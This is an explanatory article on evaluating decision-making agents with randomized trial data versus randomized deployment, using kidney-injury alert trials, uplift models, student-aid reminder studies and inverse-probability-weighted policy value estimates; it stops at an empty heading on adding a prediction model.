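# Scoring AI agents on randomized trial data as a stand-in for randomized deployment

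## The two tests and why one is used in place of the other

Scoring AI agents on randomized trial data is a way to judge them before anyone uses them. An agent here is any system that takes the record of a person or case and returns a prediction or a recommended action, whether it is a linear formula or a large language model. The evaluator runs the agent on records from an earlier experiment in which chance decided who got a treatment, such as a drug, a discount or a warning, and checks its outputs against the recorded outcomes. The more direct test is randomized deployment, in which chance decides which people or sites get the agent and the evaluator compares their outcomes with those of the rest. Randomized deployment measures what a prospective user wants to know, but it is slow and expensive, so evaluators are often tempted to use the trial-data score instead.

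### A randomized trial of a hospital alert

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of the kidneys' filtering capacity. It occurs in roughly 15% of hospital patients, produces no symptoms of its own, and is recorded in the electronic record in fewer than half of cases. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested whether a pop-up warning to clinicians would help. Software at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island checked each patient's blood results when someone opened the chart. If the results met the definition of kidney injury, the software enrolled the patient and assigned them at random, with equal probability, to the alert group or the usual-care group. In the alert group, clinicians with authority to write orders saw the warning, with a link to suggested tests. In the usual-care group, the software logged a "silent"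 alert that nobody saw. The trial enrolled 6,030 patients over 22 months. Its main outcome was whether, within 14 days, the injury progressed to a higher stage or the patient went on dialysis or died.

That is a randomized trial. The alert is the action (in medical language, the treatment), and each patient's chance of receiving it, here one half, is the assignment probability. The researchers set that probability, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards.

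What such a trial can reveal is easiest to state in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a patient gets through the 14 days without progression, dialysis or death, and 0 otherwise. Each patient then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with an alert, and Y(0), the outcome without one. The effect of the alert on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe this difference. If a patient's coin came up heads and the patient died on the ninth day, the record contains Y(1) = 0 and is blank about Y(0). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues (2021), in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*, draw the consequence that even an "individualized" effect is really an average over people who share the same recorded characteristics. With x for those characteristics, it is

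τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E stands for the average over all such patients.

### Why the coin matters

Suppose the alert has no effect, and doctors decide who gets it rather than a coin flip. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are very sick, and 40% of them will do badly; the other 500 are less sick, and 10% of them will do badly. The doctors switch the alert on for 400 of the very sick patients and 100 of the less sick. Among patients with the alert, 170 of 500 do badly (34%), compared with 80 of 500 without it (16%). The alert looks harmful because severity affected both who got it and who did badly. Statisticians call this confounding. An analyst who has severity on file can correct for it by comparing patients who were similarly sick, but can't do the same for common causes that nobody recorded.

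Assigning patients by coin flip removes systematic differences between the two groups, whether or not those differences were recorded. Each group gets about 250 very sick and 250 less sick patients, so about 25% of each group do badly, and the comparison correctly shows no benefit from the alert. Chance imbalances remain, but they shrink as the trial grows.

Time can be the hidden common cause. In a second trial, of 5,060 patients, the alert prompted clinicians to reconsider certain drugs that may harm the kidneys. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, also looked at comparable patients from before the trial. Of those earlier patients, 16.8% had progressed, needed dialysis or died. During the trial the figure was 23.1% with the alert and 25.3% without it. A hospital that had switched the alert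 on for everybody and compared outcomes before and after would have concluded that it made patients worse. The more likely explanation is that the COVID-19 pandemic made this group of patients sicker. Only the comparison with patients randomized to usual care in the same months removes that effect.

The formal argument takes two steps. For patients with characteristics x, writing A = 1 for those who got the alert,

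E[Y(1) | X = x] = E[Y(1) | A = 1, X = x] = E[Y | A = 1, X = x].

The first equality holds because the coin flip is independent of patients' potential outcomes, a condition called exchangeability. The second holds if the outcome recorded for an alerted patient is that patient's outcome under the alert being studied. This condition, called consistency, fails if "alert" refers to several different things. The same argument with A = 0 gives E[Y(0) | X = x], and subtraction gives τ(x), so differences that cannot be observed are expressed entirely in terms of data. As Hoogland and colleagues explain, the argument also requires that every kind of patient had some chance of each action (positivity), which a randomized trial guarantees by design. It usually also assumes that the action taken for one patient does not affect another patient's outcome (no interference).

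Randomization does not guarantee that last assumption. A doctor who has seen twenty kidney alerts may start looking for kidney injury in patients whose alerts are silent, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any effect. Wilson and colleagues enlarged the first trial by 20% to allow for this "contamination" but later found no sign of it in the data.

### Held-out data

People who had no part in a trial can use its records once it is over. The first kidney trial's records are public as the dataset *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), and *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) uses them to compare ten alert rules. Two are trivial (alert for every patient, alert for none). The other eight are learned from the data and select which patients should trigger an alert.

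Unlike a fixed rule, a learned rule with many adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in the patients it learned from, so scoring it on those same patients will overstate its performance. The usual remedy is to hold some records back. The analysts built the rules on 70% of the patients and scored them on the other 30%, then repeated this with 30 different random splits so that the ranking would not depend on one lucky split. They also gave the rules only information available before randomization. Anything recorded later may be a result of the alert, and grouping patients by such information can bias the comparison despite the randomization.

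### Randomizing the action and randomizing the agent

The kidney trials randomly assigned whether an alert appeared for each patient. A hospital testing one of the selective rules might instead randomly assign the system to some wards and not others. Within the wards that had it, the agent, not chance, would decide which patients triggered an alert.

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of this kind. The trial randomized 79 anesthesia physicians, who together treated more than 12,000 surgical patients within two years. One group saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery on screen, while the other worked as usual. Most trials of language models similarly randomize people's access to the system. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on discussions of 16 such studies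 with the people who ran them. Fifteen were randomized trials with a group that had access to the model and a control group. The median study had 110 participants.

Researchers disagree about which unit to randomize. Kappen and colleagues recommend randomizing whole practices or practitioners, so that a doctor doesn't carry lessons from one group of patients to the other. Wilson and colleagues, in the 2023 trial, cite simulations in which randomizing individual patients and enrolling more of them is more efficient.

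The line between action and agent is not always sharp. A system that alerts for every case of kidney injury is also an agent, so a trial that randomizes its alerts is also a randomized deployment of it at the level of the patient. Randomizing the action and randomizing the agent become different designs once the agent treats patients differently from one another. Yale University's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, a registered trial with 2,046 patients, uses a third design that is intermediate between the two. A model estimates whether each patient is likely to benefit from an alert, and then, at random, the hospital either follows the model's advice or does the opposite. This randomizes the agent's whole rule, but compares it with the opposite rule rather than with ordinary care.

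### Four quantities that all pass for performance

People use "performance on trial data" loosely to mean any of three different quantities, none of which is the result of deploying the agent.

A prediction score, such as mean squared error or ROC-AUC, measures how well predicted outcomes match observed ones. ROC-AUC here is the chance that a patient who did badly had a higher predicted risk than a patient who did not. Both the prediction and the outcome are known for every held-out patient, so the only inference is that new patients will resemble them. However, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* warns that such a metric does not show whether acting on the output improves patients' outcomes.

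Accuracy about treatment effects means how close the agent's estimate of τ(x) comes to the true effect, or at least whether it ranks people correctly by how much they stand to gain. No record contains the true effect. An evaluator can observe only the difference in average outcomes between alerted and unalerted patients within a group, such as the fifth of patients with the highest predicted benefit, and has to infer anything finer than that group average.

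The policy value is the average outcome if every patient received the action that the agent's rule chooses. If π(x) is the action for a patient with record x, then

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))].

Each patient had a one-half chance of being assigned an alert, so the assignment matched any given rule's choice for about half of the patients. The trial recorded those patients' outcomes under the rule, but the evaluator must infer what would have happened to the others. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* estimates that 79.7% of patients would avoid progression, dialysis and death if no one got an alert, and 79.5% would under the best of the learned rules. That difference is well within the noise expected from 6,030 patients.

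The deployment effect is the difference in average outcome between those randomly given the agent and those not. The evaluator observes both averages and infers only that the difference is not due to chance and that it will hold in other settings. The difference includes the effect of everything that happens between the agent's output and the patient, such as a clinician closing the pop-up without reading it.

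Policy value is a level and deployment effect is a difference, so to compare them we subtract the value of current practice, π₀, from the value of the policy, π. The deployment effect predicted from the trial records is then V(π) − V(π₀). For the best learned rule, at a hospital that now sends no alerts, this is −0.2 percentage points.

### Why anyone wants a substitute

Trials need a lot of patients. Wilson and colleagues expected 24.5% of patients in usual care to have the bad outcome and wanted to detect a fall to 19.6%. They needed 2,512 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting it. A developer can easily have a thousand candidate agents, since each change of a setting yields a new one. Testing each against its own control group would take about five million patients, and sharing one control group would still take two and a half million. Telling two decent agents apart would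 take even more patients per agent, because the difference between them is probably smaller and halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample. Kappen and colleagues say that medicine has too many prediction models to run a large trial of each.

Randomized trials vary widely in how long they take. The first kidney trial, which automated enrollment and randomization inside the record system, enrolled its 6,030 patients in under two years. A trial at the University of Chicago, in which a machine-learning risk score triggered a visit from a kidney specialist, ran from March 2019 to August 2024 and randomized 180 patients, according to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*. The expense also depends a good deal on what the agent sets in motion, since a specialist's time costs more than a pop-up. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees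 described a further difficulty with language models. The developer may update the model during the study, so that the result applies to a system that is no longer available.

Scoring an agent on old records also avoids exposing new patients to harm. Ethics boards let the first kidney trial proceed without patients' consent because a pop-up alert seemed to carry minimal risk, yet at two of the six hospitals more patients died with the alert than without it. Wilson and colleagues treat that finding as a hypothesis to follow up, but it is a reason for caution about testing agents on people merely because the agents seem harmless.

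*Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) recommends using existing trial data as an efficient way to evaluate treatment rules. Yan (2025) goes further in *A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees*, using predictive scores on randomized test data to approximate performance after random deployment.

Scores on trial data can stand in for randomized deployment only if the agent that scores better also does better when people deploy it, and only studies that run both tests can show whether this is true. For someone choosing between two agents, the two tests only need to rank them in the same order. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent at all needs more from the score, which must at least show correctly whether the agent beats current practice.

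## Why accurate outcome predictions need not give good decisions

The prediction score is the easiest score to compute from trial data, and random assignment gives it a causal meaning that it lacks on ordinary records. An agent whose prediction error is small enough will make good decisions, but the required error can be very small. Above that threshold, the agent with the lower error may well make worse decisions.

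### What the squared error measures

Let f(x, a) be the outcome that an agent predicts for a case with record x under action a. For kidney alerts, the agent would give two probabilities that a patient gets through the 14 days, one with an alert and one without. Let μ(x, a) = E[Y(a) | X = x] be the true average outcome, and let p(a | x) be the assignment probability. Each held-out case has a record X, an assigned action A and an outcome Y, so the evaluator can average (Y − f(X, A))² over the cases.

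The error in each case has two parts:

Y − f(X, A) = [Y − μ(X, A)] + [μ(X, A) − f(X, A)].

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross-product. Chance decided the action, so among cases with record x that got action a, the average of Y is μ(x, a), and the first bracket averages zero. The second bracket is a fixed number for all of those cases. The cross-product therefore averages zero too, which leaves

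E[(Y − f(X, A))²] = E[(Y − μ(X, A))²] + E[Σₐ p(a | X) (f(X, a) − μ(X, a))²].

The first term on the right is noise that no agent can reduce if it sees only the record, because patients with identical records have different outcomes. The second term, the excess error (ε from here on), is the squared distance between the agent's predictions and the true average outcomes, with each action weighted by its assignment probability.

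The same algebra works on records from ordinary care, except that the average outcome of those who happened to get action a replaces μ(x, a). In the earlier example, doctors switched on a useless alert mainly for very sick patients, and 34% of patients with the alert did badly, compared with 16% of those without it. An agent that cannot see severity would get the best score on those records by predicting exactly these figures, and would then advise against a harmless alert. On randomized records, it could get the best score only by predicting 25% both with and without the alert.

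If a trial treats 90% of its patients, the formula gives errors about untreated outcomes only a tenth of the weight in the excess error, although a decision depends equally on the predictions with and without treatment.

The evaluator sees only the total squared error, which combines noise and excess error. About 21% of patients in the first kidney trial had the bad outcome, so an agent that predicts a 79% chance of a good outcome for everybody has a squared error of 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.166. If another agent gets 0.150, it is the better predictor, because the noise is the same for both and cancels when we subtract. But nobody knows how much of the 0.150 is noise, so its excess error might be 0.001 or 0.05.

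### How much a prediction error can cost

The obvious way to turn such an agent into a policy is to choose the action with the best predicted outcome. For a given record x, let a* be the action that is really best and â the one the agent picks. The loss is μ(x, a*) − μ(x, â). The agent picked â, so f(x, â) is at least as large as f(x, a*), and adding their difference to the loss can only increase it:

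μ(x, a*) − μ(x, â) ≤ [μ(x, a*) − f(x, a*)] + [f(x, â) − μ(x, â)].

An agent chooses wrongly only if it underestimates the value of the best action or overestimates the value of the one it picks, and the two errors together must be at least as large as the difference in value between the actions. If none of its predictions for x is off by more than e, the loss is at most 2e. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves an inequality of this form for rules that choose actions by risk-sensitive criteria.

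To get from one record to the whole population, call the two brackets u and v. Whatever their values, (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²). Both u² and v² appear in the excess error, each with a weight no smaller than p_min, the smallest assignment probability in the trial. So the squared loss at x is at most 2/p_min times the excess error at x. Averaging over cases, and using the fact that the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, gives

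V(π*) − V(π) ≤ √(2ε / p_min),

where π* is the best possible policy and π is the agent's.

With equal assignment to two actions, the bound on the agent's shortfall from the best policy is 2√ε, where ε is the excess error. Guaranteeing that an agent comes within one percentage point of the best policy therefore requires an excess error of at most 0.000025, which means predictions that are typically off by no more than half a percentage point. With a 90/10 split, the bound rises to about 4.5√ε, and the same guarantee requires an excess error one-fifth as large.

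Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance Guarantees for Individualized Treatment Rules*, start from a bound of the same form, 2√(ε / p_min), which is looser by a factor of √2. They then show that the square-root bound often overstates the loss. A small error will not change the choice when two actions differ a lot, and the wrong choice loses little when they hardly differ. The loss therefore depends on how many cases have a small gap between the best two actions. If the share of cases in which the best action beats the next best by t or less is at most C·t^α, for some constants C and α, then the loss is at most a constant times ε^((1+α)/(2+α)).

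When α = 0, the condition does not restrict the effects, and the bound on the loss is again proportional to the square root of the excess error. If the effects are spread evenly on both sides of zero, α is 1 and the exponent rises to 2/3. If every case has a gap of at least some fixed amount δ, the loss is at most 4ε/(p_min·δ), which is proportional to the excess error itself. Reducing the excess error by a factor of 100 therefore lowers the bound on the loss by a factor of 10 when α = 0, about 22 when α = 1, and 100 when every gap is at least δ.

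These results justify the common practice of collecting more trial data and fitting a flexible model to reduce prediction error and thereby improve decisions. However, they only limit how bad an agent can be and don't establish which of two agents is better, which is what an evaluator choosing between them needs to know.

### Two agents in the wrong order

Take a trial with two equally large groups of patients and a coin flip for treatment. In group A, treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.55. In group B it lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.45. Two agents predict these chances:

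| | Truth | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, untreated | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Group A, treated | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Group B, untreated | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Group B, treated | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Excess error | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.04 |
| Value of its choices | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

Agent 1's predictions are never off by more than 0.03, but it gets both decisions wrong. It withholds the treatment from group A and gives it to group B, so the average recovery rate is (0.50 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475, the lowest any policy can produce. Agent 2 greatly overestimates recovery rates for both groups, but it treats only group A and achieves an average of 0.525, the highest possible.

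The noise here is about 0.2488, so with many records an evaluator would see squared errors of about 0.2497 for Agent 1 and 0.2888 for Agent 2. An agent that predicted 0.50 for every patient would get 0.2500. Agent 1 predicts better than either, yet a hospital would do better by treating everyone, treating no one or flipping a coin (0.500 in each case) than by following Agent 1.

Both agents' losses are consistent with the bound. With equal assignment, Agent 1 can lose at most 0.06 and loses 0.05, while Agent 2 can lose at most 0.40 and loses 0.

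We can see what went wrong by splitting the excess error once more. For a given record, let e₁ be the agent's error about the treated outcome and e₀ its error about the untreated one. With equal assignment,

½(e₁² + e₀²) = ((e₁ + e₀)/2)² + ((e₁ − e₀)/2)².

The first square on the right is the error in the general level of outcomes. The second contains e₁ − e₀, the error in the predicted treatment effect, and only this part can change a decision. Agent 2's error is all in the level, so subtracting 0.20 from each of its predictions would make them perfect. Agent 1 is wrong only about the effect, predicting −0.01 in group A, where the truth is +0.05, and +0.01 in group B, where the truth is −0.05.

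Qian and Murphy also prove a sharper bound of the same form, which replaces the whole excess error with the error in what they call the treatment effect term, the part of a prediction that remains after subtracting its average over the actions. They point out that no reverse inequality can hold, because many different predictions, some of them very inaccurate, lead to the same best choices.

Even in this example, any agent with an excess error below about 0.0003 must choose correctly in both groups. To choose wrongly in either group, its predicted effect there must be off by at least 0.05, which alone adds about 0.0003 to the excess error. Agent 1's excess error is three times that. But the evaluator doesn't know the noise, and so can't tell whether an agent's excess error is below this threshold.

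Yan, who uses prediction scores to approximate performance after deployment, gives a theorem that if one model has a lower squared error than another for every action, it also has a lower error in the effects. The theorem assumes that both models are unbiased given the characteristics of the case. It does not apply to Agent 1 and the other agent because neither is unbiased within the groups, which is why Agent 1 can have the lower error for both actions but the larger error in the effects.

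Yan proposes to check for bias by testing whether the errors average zero over the whole dataset and over 30 random subsets. Agent 2 would fail this test, but Agent 1 would pass because its errors of +0.03 and −0.03 cancel out over the whole trial and, apart from chance, in any random subset. Yan says that these checks can refute the assumption but never prove it. A stricter check would test each combination of group and action separately, but it would need about 2,200 patients in each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of 0.03. Real records also have far more than two kinds of patient, and nobody knows in advance which ones to separate.

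The usual methods can produce an agent like Agent 1. Qian and Murphy give an example in which the standard method produces the wrong rule, even with unlimited data. Each patient has a score X, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the trial assigns one of two treatments, A = 1 or A = −1, by coin flip. The average response is (X − 1/3)²·A, so treatment 1 is at least as good for everybody, and giving it to everybody has a value of 4/9, or about 0.444. If the model assumes that the treatment effect is linear in X, the rule from the least-squares fit gives treatment 1 only to patients with X below 2/3. This rule makes the wrong choice for one patient in six and lowers the value to 29/81, or about 0.358.

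A linear model could have produced the best rule, since a flat line above zero assigns treatment 1 to everyone. Least squares instead gives a sloping line, which fits the curve better on average but crosses zero where the curve does not. Qian and Murphy's remedy is a much richer model, with a penalty that limits the use of unnecessary variables. The same problem appeared in tests at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, where the model with the lowest prediction error led to the worst decisions.

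### ROC-AUC and the agent that ignores the treatment

Squared error at least increases when an agent mispredicts treated or untreated outcomes. ROC-AUC can be high even when the agent's predictions get the treatment's effect wrong or ignore the treatment entirely, because it compares the predicted risks of different patients. A treatment decision requires comparing two possible outcomes for the same patient.

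Suppose half of a hospital's patients are very sick, with a 40% risk of a bad outcome, and half are less sick, with a 10% risk. An alert lowers the risk by five percentage points for half of each group and raises it by five points for the other half, and each patient's record shows which half they belong to. The alerts are assigned at random, as before.

An agent that predicts from severity alone has an ROC-AUC of 0.70. It gives each patient the same prediction with and without an alert, so it can't help a doctor decide whom to alert. A second agent ignores severity but correctly identifies which patients an alert would help. It predicts a risk of 20% with an alert for patients the alert helps, 30% with an alert for patients it harms, and 25% for everyone without an alert. Its ROC-AUC is 0.55, barely better than guessing. Yet a hospital that used it to choose whom to alert would cut bad outcomes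 from 25% to 22.5%, the lowest rate any policy can achieve here. An agent that used both kinds of information would reach 0.725, so adding all the information needed for the alert decision raises the severity agent's score by only 0.025.

These proportions are invented, but the pattern is common because people usually vary much more in how sick they are than in how much one intervention helps them. People who build uplift models, which estimate how much an action changes an outcome, know this problem. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference Based Single-branch Ensemble Trees For Uplift Modeling*, note that predicting the outcome more accurately doesn't necessarily make a model better at finding the people who would gain most.

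Even when an agent ignores the treatment, people use its predictions to decide whom to treat, following a rule of their own. They might treat the patients at highest risk, or withhold treatment from those who seem beyond help. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumor was growing before treatment. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. A doctor might withhold palliative radiotherapy from these patients, thinking they won't live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the doctor would be withholding it from the patients it helps most.

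Checking the model again after deployment wouldn't reveal the mistake. The patients who no longer get radiotherapy die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model still looks accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models has no item that would catch this, and that neither more data nor a better algorithm would help.

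### Risk and benefit in the field

People often choose whom to treat by predicted outcome, partly because this needs no experiment. A company can learn from its ordinary records who is likely to cancel a subscription, but to learn which customers a discount would keep, it has to give the discount to some and not others.

In 2018, Ascarza published one of the first direct comparisons of two ways to choose customers for a retention program. Choosing them by their predicted risk of leaving did considerably worse than choosing them by the program's estimated effect on them. Presumably, some of the customers at highest risk have already decided to leave, and no offer will change their minds.

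Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, made the comparison in detail, using data on more than 53,000 students at community colleges of the City University of New York. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the priority deadline of June 30. In 2017 and 2018 the university and the nonprofit ideas42 sent randomly chosen students a series of texts and emails with deadlines, tips and offers of help, while the others got only the usual emails from their college. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

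Athey and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which students a college should remind if it can remind only half of them. They used the 2017 records of 25,167 students, half of whom were in the control group (in 2018, only 14% were). They split the students into ten parts, built each rule on nine and scored it on the tenth. All the results are therefore estimates from trial records, and nobody sent reminders according to these rules.

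Choosing students at random would deliver half of the total gain. A causal forest delivered about 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 77%. This method averages thousands of decision trees built to separate people with large effects from people with small ones. Reminding the students least likely to file on their own, the intuitive choice because they have the most room to improve, did clearly worse than choosing at random. It raised filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the total gain.

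The reverse rule, which reminds the students most likely to file anyway, uses the same predictions. If one half of the students accounts for less than a third of the gain, the other half must account for more than two-thirds, so this rule did about as well as the causal forest, and it did better when the college could remind larger shares of its students. Any prediction score, whether squared error or ROC-AUC, would be identical for the two rules. Their results differed only because they reminded students in opposite orders, and prediction scores don't measure which order is better.

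Athey and colleagues think that text reminders mostly help people who are already close to filing. Many of the others had dropped out before the reminders went out, and the reminders affected them less.

### The kidney alerts again

Acute kidney injury is one of the strongest predictors of death in a hospital record. Patients who have it are nearly ten times as likely to die in the hospital, which is a large part of the case for alerting doctors to it. But in the first Yale trial, Wilson and colleagues found that 21.3% of patients with an alert had progression, dialysis or death, compared with 20.9% of those without (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Doctors did respond to the alerts, ordering intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients with an alert and 34.8% of those without, and adding kidney injury to the problem list for 70% and 63%, respectively.

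The effect of the alerts differed greatly between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had about an eighth of the patients, 24.3% of patients had the bad outcome with an alert and 16.3% without, and 15.6% died with an alert compared with 8.6% without. At the four teaching hospitals the relative risk was 0.97, which is compatible with no effect. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they decided to group them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, so the finding is weaker evidence than its P value of 0.006 suggests. They could not explain the difference by the patients' characteristics or the changes in care they measured.

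If alerts really did harm patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, a good risk model's predictions would not have shown it. Without alerts, patients there did better than the trial's average, so withholding alerts for low-risk patients might have protected some of them by luck.

An earlier trial allows a more direct comparison of risk and benefit. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the trial, which assigned 1,201 patients at the University of Pennsylvania to an alert and 1,192 to usual care, and found no difference in creatinine, dialysis or death after seven days. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to filter it. A later analysis of 2,278 of these patients examined whether the alert had helped some and harmed others. The analysts trained three uplift models and one ordinary risk model on 70% of the patients, then divided the remaining 30% by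 each model's score.

All three uplift models separated patients whom the alert helped from those it didn't. Among patients with high uplift scores, the median rise in creatinine was 5.3% smaller with the alert. Among those with low scores, it was 5.3% larger, so the overall effect may have been zero because benefit and harm canceled out. The risk model did not separate these groups. High uplift scores were more common among older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine, and the analysts suggested that alerts help most when the injury develops slowly and is easy to overlook.

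This is good evidence that risk and benefit were different things in that trial. It is weaker evidence that benefit-based alerts would save lives, because the outcome was a three-day change in a blood test and the held-out group had fewer than 700 patients. On the larger Yale trial, even the best learned rule did no better than sending no alerts. It is also unclear whether alerts help much on average. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, although the injury progressed less often in patients with alerts.

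### When predicted risk is good enough

Treatment effects are hard to estimate. When the estimates are very noisy, targeting by predicted outcome can work better than targeting by estimated effect, because the predictions can be precise enough to be more useful even though the decision depends on the effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost made this case in 2022, in a comparison that Athey and colleagues cite.

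The student-aid trial shows how much harder it is to estimate effects than baseline rates. In a group of 1,000 similar students, half of them sent reminders, the 500 without reminders would give the baseline filing rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The reminder's effect is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error would be larger, about 3.1 points. The effects also vary less. Baseline rates can differ between groups by tens of points, but in 2017 the effect differed by only three to five points between students with above-median and below-median predicted effects. Data that sort students quite well by baseline can therefore sort them rather badly by benefit.

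Athey and colleagues checked their forest's calibration by comparing the predicted differences in effect with the actual ones. A slope of 1 would mean that the predictions were the right size, and 0 that they were pure noise. The slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, so the predicted differences reflected real ones but were too large. The researchers also tuned the forest once for low error in the estimated effects and once for the value of the resulting choices, but in this case the two settings gave similar results.

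Their best rule predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the chance of filing. On this assumption, a reminder that lifts a student from 37% to 43% would lift one who starts at 50% to about 56%, but would lift one at 5% only to 6.3% and one at 95% only to 96.1%. The rule therefore prioritizes students with middling chances of filing. By reminding half of the students, it delivered about 75% of the total gain (95% confidence interval 67% to 84%), compared with 68% for the causal forest, which relied much less on assumptions to estimate the effects.

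The same curve suggests that targeting by risk should work when the bad outcome is fairly rare. If an intervention shifts everyone's log-odds equally, people gain more the closer they are to even odds. When the outcome is that rare, the people at highest risk are the closest to even odds, so ranking by risk gives nearly the same list as ranking by benefit. The two rankings also match for a drug that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, since it spares eight in a hundred patients whose risk is 40% and two in a hundred whose risk is 10%. But 63% of the students in the control group missed the deadline, and those at highest risk were well past even odds, where a reminder achieves little.

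Hospital deaths are on the favorable side for most patients, and there is at least one large success. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients that met its primary outcome. A model read electrocardiograms and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. But low risk doesn't guarantee success. In the University of Chicago trial, a high risk score triggered specialist visits, which failed to prevent kidney injury. Commenting on that trial in Pharmacy Times (2026), Koyner called for research into which of the specialists' recommendations matter most, a question that a better risk score would not answer.

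The risk ranking is also less reliable when effects vary more for reasons unrelated to risk. Athey and colleagues simulated this with data modeled on the 2017 trial. When such variation was modest, the simple rule based on baseline risk did better than the causal forest, and its advantage grew when they halved the sample from about 22,000 students to 11,000. When they tripled the variation, the causal forest did better. A hybrid that used both the baseline and the forest's estimates came close to the better of the two in each case, so it is a sensible default for someone who doesn't know which situation applies.

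Even a rule based purely on risk needs evidence from a trial, though. Before the experiment, a college could have argued as plausibly for reminding the least likely filers first as for starting with the most likely. Athey and colleagues settled the question by using the records of who got a reminder and who then filed to score the choices instead of the predictions.

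## Estimating the value of an agent's decisions from trial records

An evaluator can estimate the policy value from the people whose random assignment matched the agent's choice. The evaluator takes a weighted average of their outcomes, weighting each person by the inverse of their assignment probability so that they also represent the people who got a different action.

### Matching and weighting

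For n held-out cases, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is over all n cases, but cases whose assignment differs from the agent's choice contribute nothing. If the trial gave a drug to one person in five, each matching person who got the drug counts five times.

To see that the estimate is unbiased, take the cases with record x. Their assignment matches the agent's choice with probability p(π(x) | x). Because chance decided the assignment, the matching cases have an average outcome of μ(x, π(x)), and each has weight 1/p(π(x) | x). The average contribution of a case with record x is therefore

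p(π(x) | x) · μ(x, π(x)) / p(π(x) | x) = μ(x, π(x)).

The assignment probability cancels, and averaging over all records gives E[μ(X, π(X))], which is V(π). The argument requires that the trial had a nonzero probability of assigning each action the agent chooses, and that nobody used the held-out outcomes to build the agent. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017), in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, prove the result for any number of actions and any kind of outcome. Uplift modeling researchers call their estimate the expected outcome metric, though statisticians used inverse-probability weights long before.

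Take a trial that assigned eight people to treatment (1) or no treatment (0) by coin flip, so that every weight is 2:

| Person | Agent recommends | Trial assigned | Outcome | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no match, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no match, 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no match, 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
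| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no match, 0 |

The weighted outcomes add up to 6, so the agent's estimated value is 6/8 = 0.75. A policy of treating everyone matches the trial assignments of persons 1, 3, 6 and 8. Two of them had good outcomes, so the policy's estimated value is 4/8 = 0.50. A policy of treating no one matches the assignments of persons 2, 4, 5 and 7, and its estimated value is also 0.50.

Eight people are far too few to conclude that the agent is better. The standard error of the 0.75 is about 0.37, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.47, even though the average can't exceed 1. An exact interval for three good outcomes among four matches runs from 0.19 to 0.99. The agent scores higher than treating everyone only because person 5 had a good outcome. Otherwise, the two policies would have tied at 0.50.

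At the same value, reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 9,400 people. Much of this error comes from chance variation in how many people match. The evaluator can remove that part by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which in a 50/50 trial means averaging the outcomes of the matching people. This "self-normalized" estimate has a slight bias that shrinks toward zero as the trial grows, but needs only about 3,750 people for the same precision. Comparing two agents on the same records can be even more precise, because cases on which they agree cancel out of the difference.

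### Adding a prediction model

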